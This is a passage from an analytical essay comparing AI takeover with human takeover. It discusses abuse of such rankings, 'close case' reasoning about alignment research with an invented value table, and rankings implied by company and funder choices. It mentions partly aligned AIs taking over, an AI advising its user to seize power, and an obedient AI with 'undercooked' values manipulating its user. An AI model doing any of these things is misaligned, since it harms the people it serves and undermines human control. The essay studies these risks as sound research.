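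Even decent people might find this reasoning convincing. In the comments on Herd and cousin_it's 2026 debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey…*, Herd agreed that good people might refuse to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed. But he thought they would overcome their scruples once an AI told them that everyone might otherwise die. He called taking over "the sensible thing" in that case, at least if the AI was smart enough to be reliable on the question. A vicious person could get the same advice from his own AI, especially if he had made clear he wanted it.

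A ranking can be true even if people might abuse it, but it doesn't by itself justify accepting an AI takeover or seizing power. An AI takeover can be the less bad of the two and still be a catastrophe. To justify seizing power, someone would have to show that a worse person was about to succeed and that his own attempt wouldn't start the struggle he feared. If five rivals each think they would be the best ruler, at least four of them are wrong. Each also has reason to distrust his own motives, because people with bad motives are more likely to seek power.

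Keeping quiet about the ranking wouldn't prevent this kind of abuse, because people who want to race already cite the danger of foreign dictators. The objection is a good reason to present a ranking carefully and to mention futures in which nobody takes over.

### Close cases

The average human takeover and the average AI takeover may be the wrong things to compare when deciding whether to work on alignment. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, explains why with a simpler example. Suppose we don't know whether humanity will eventually become peaceful or always remain violent. An asteroid could destroy either kind of world, but nuclear war is more likely to destroy a violent one, so people who prevent nuclear war save violent worlds disproportionately often. If those worlds would go on to contain more suffering than happiness, saving them could do harm. (A commenter replied that nuclear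 war could also start by accident, which wouldn't show that people were violent.)

Alignment research likewise changes the outcome only in close cases. Imagine 100 possible worlds. In 50, developers solve alignment without extra help. In 40, they fail whatever anyone does. In the remaining 10, they succeed only if more people work on the problem. The values below are invented, and the values for success allow for the chance that a human then takes over.

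| | Solved anyway | Close cases | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Future's value if alignment succeeds | 40% | 30% | – |
| Future's value if AI takes over | – | 25% | 5% |

The extra researchers affect only the close cases, where they add 5 points. That is much less than the 31 points that solving alignment seems to add if we compare the average value of the 50 successes without extra help (40%) with that of the 50 failures (9%).

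AI takeovers are less bad in the close cases because a nearly aligned AI is more likely to have kept some human values. Success is also worth less in these cases, because developers who barely solve alignment may produce AI that is only just good enough. One commenter on the 2026 debate worried that an "obedient" AI with "undercooked" values would manipulate its user. If success were worth only 20% in the close cases, extra alignment work would do more harm than good, even though it looks excellent when judged by the averages.

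Near misses might also be worse than this. In 2018, a commenter on Trammell's post expected this kind of analysis to count against methods that risk creating "almost aligned" AI. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* considers a future in which superintelligence has a fair chance of being somewhat nice and people can run plenty of informative experiments first. People still never fully solve alignment in this future, and groups of partly aligned AIs come to dominate the solar system. If near misses are worth nothing, extra alignment work adds 30 points in each close case instead of 5.

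Alignment researchers might also give an AI better values without preventing it from taking over, a benefit that the table leaves out. It is also hard to say much about close cases. Lukas Gloor, who often applies Trammell's reasoning when setting priorities, wrote in 2022 that he wasn't sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion. He also wondered whether there was something "a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds in which one's own contribution is decisive.

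This objection does rule out using a ranking based on averages to decide whether to work on alignment. But averages are still appropriate for some other decisions, such as whether to ban superintelligence. A permanent worldwide ban, if it worked, would prevent every AI takeover, including those in the hopeless worlds, so anyone considering a ban needs to know how bad AI takeovers would be on average.

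### Acting on an unstated ranking

Even people who would rather not rank the takeovers may make choices that imply a ranking. Suppose a company could make its AI more obedient, which would cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raise the chance of human takeover from 5% to 7%. If the aim is to reduce the total expected loss, the change is worth making only if human takeover is less than twice as bad as AI takeover. A funder who gives everything to alignment research, or everything to preventing coups, makes a similar judgement.

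Herd makes the same complaint about the choice between restricting powerful, obedient AI to a few people and spreading it widely. He fears that people may only get to choose between bad options, and thinks they are now choosing by "taking guesses after thinking for five minutes".

An explicit ranking would at least let other people examine the guesses behind it and see how much it depends on moral views, such as how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness.

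The reply is weaker when people can reduce one risk without accepting more of the other. Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards against both kinds of takeover, and someone can support those safeguards without any view on which takeover is worse. People's choices also don't always reveal such a view. A company may make its AI obedient only because customers pay for obedience.
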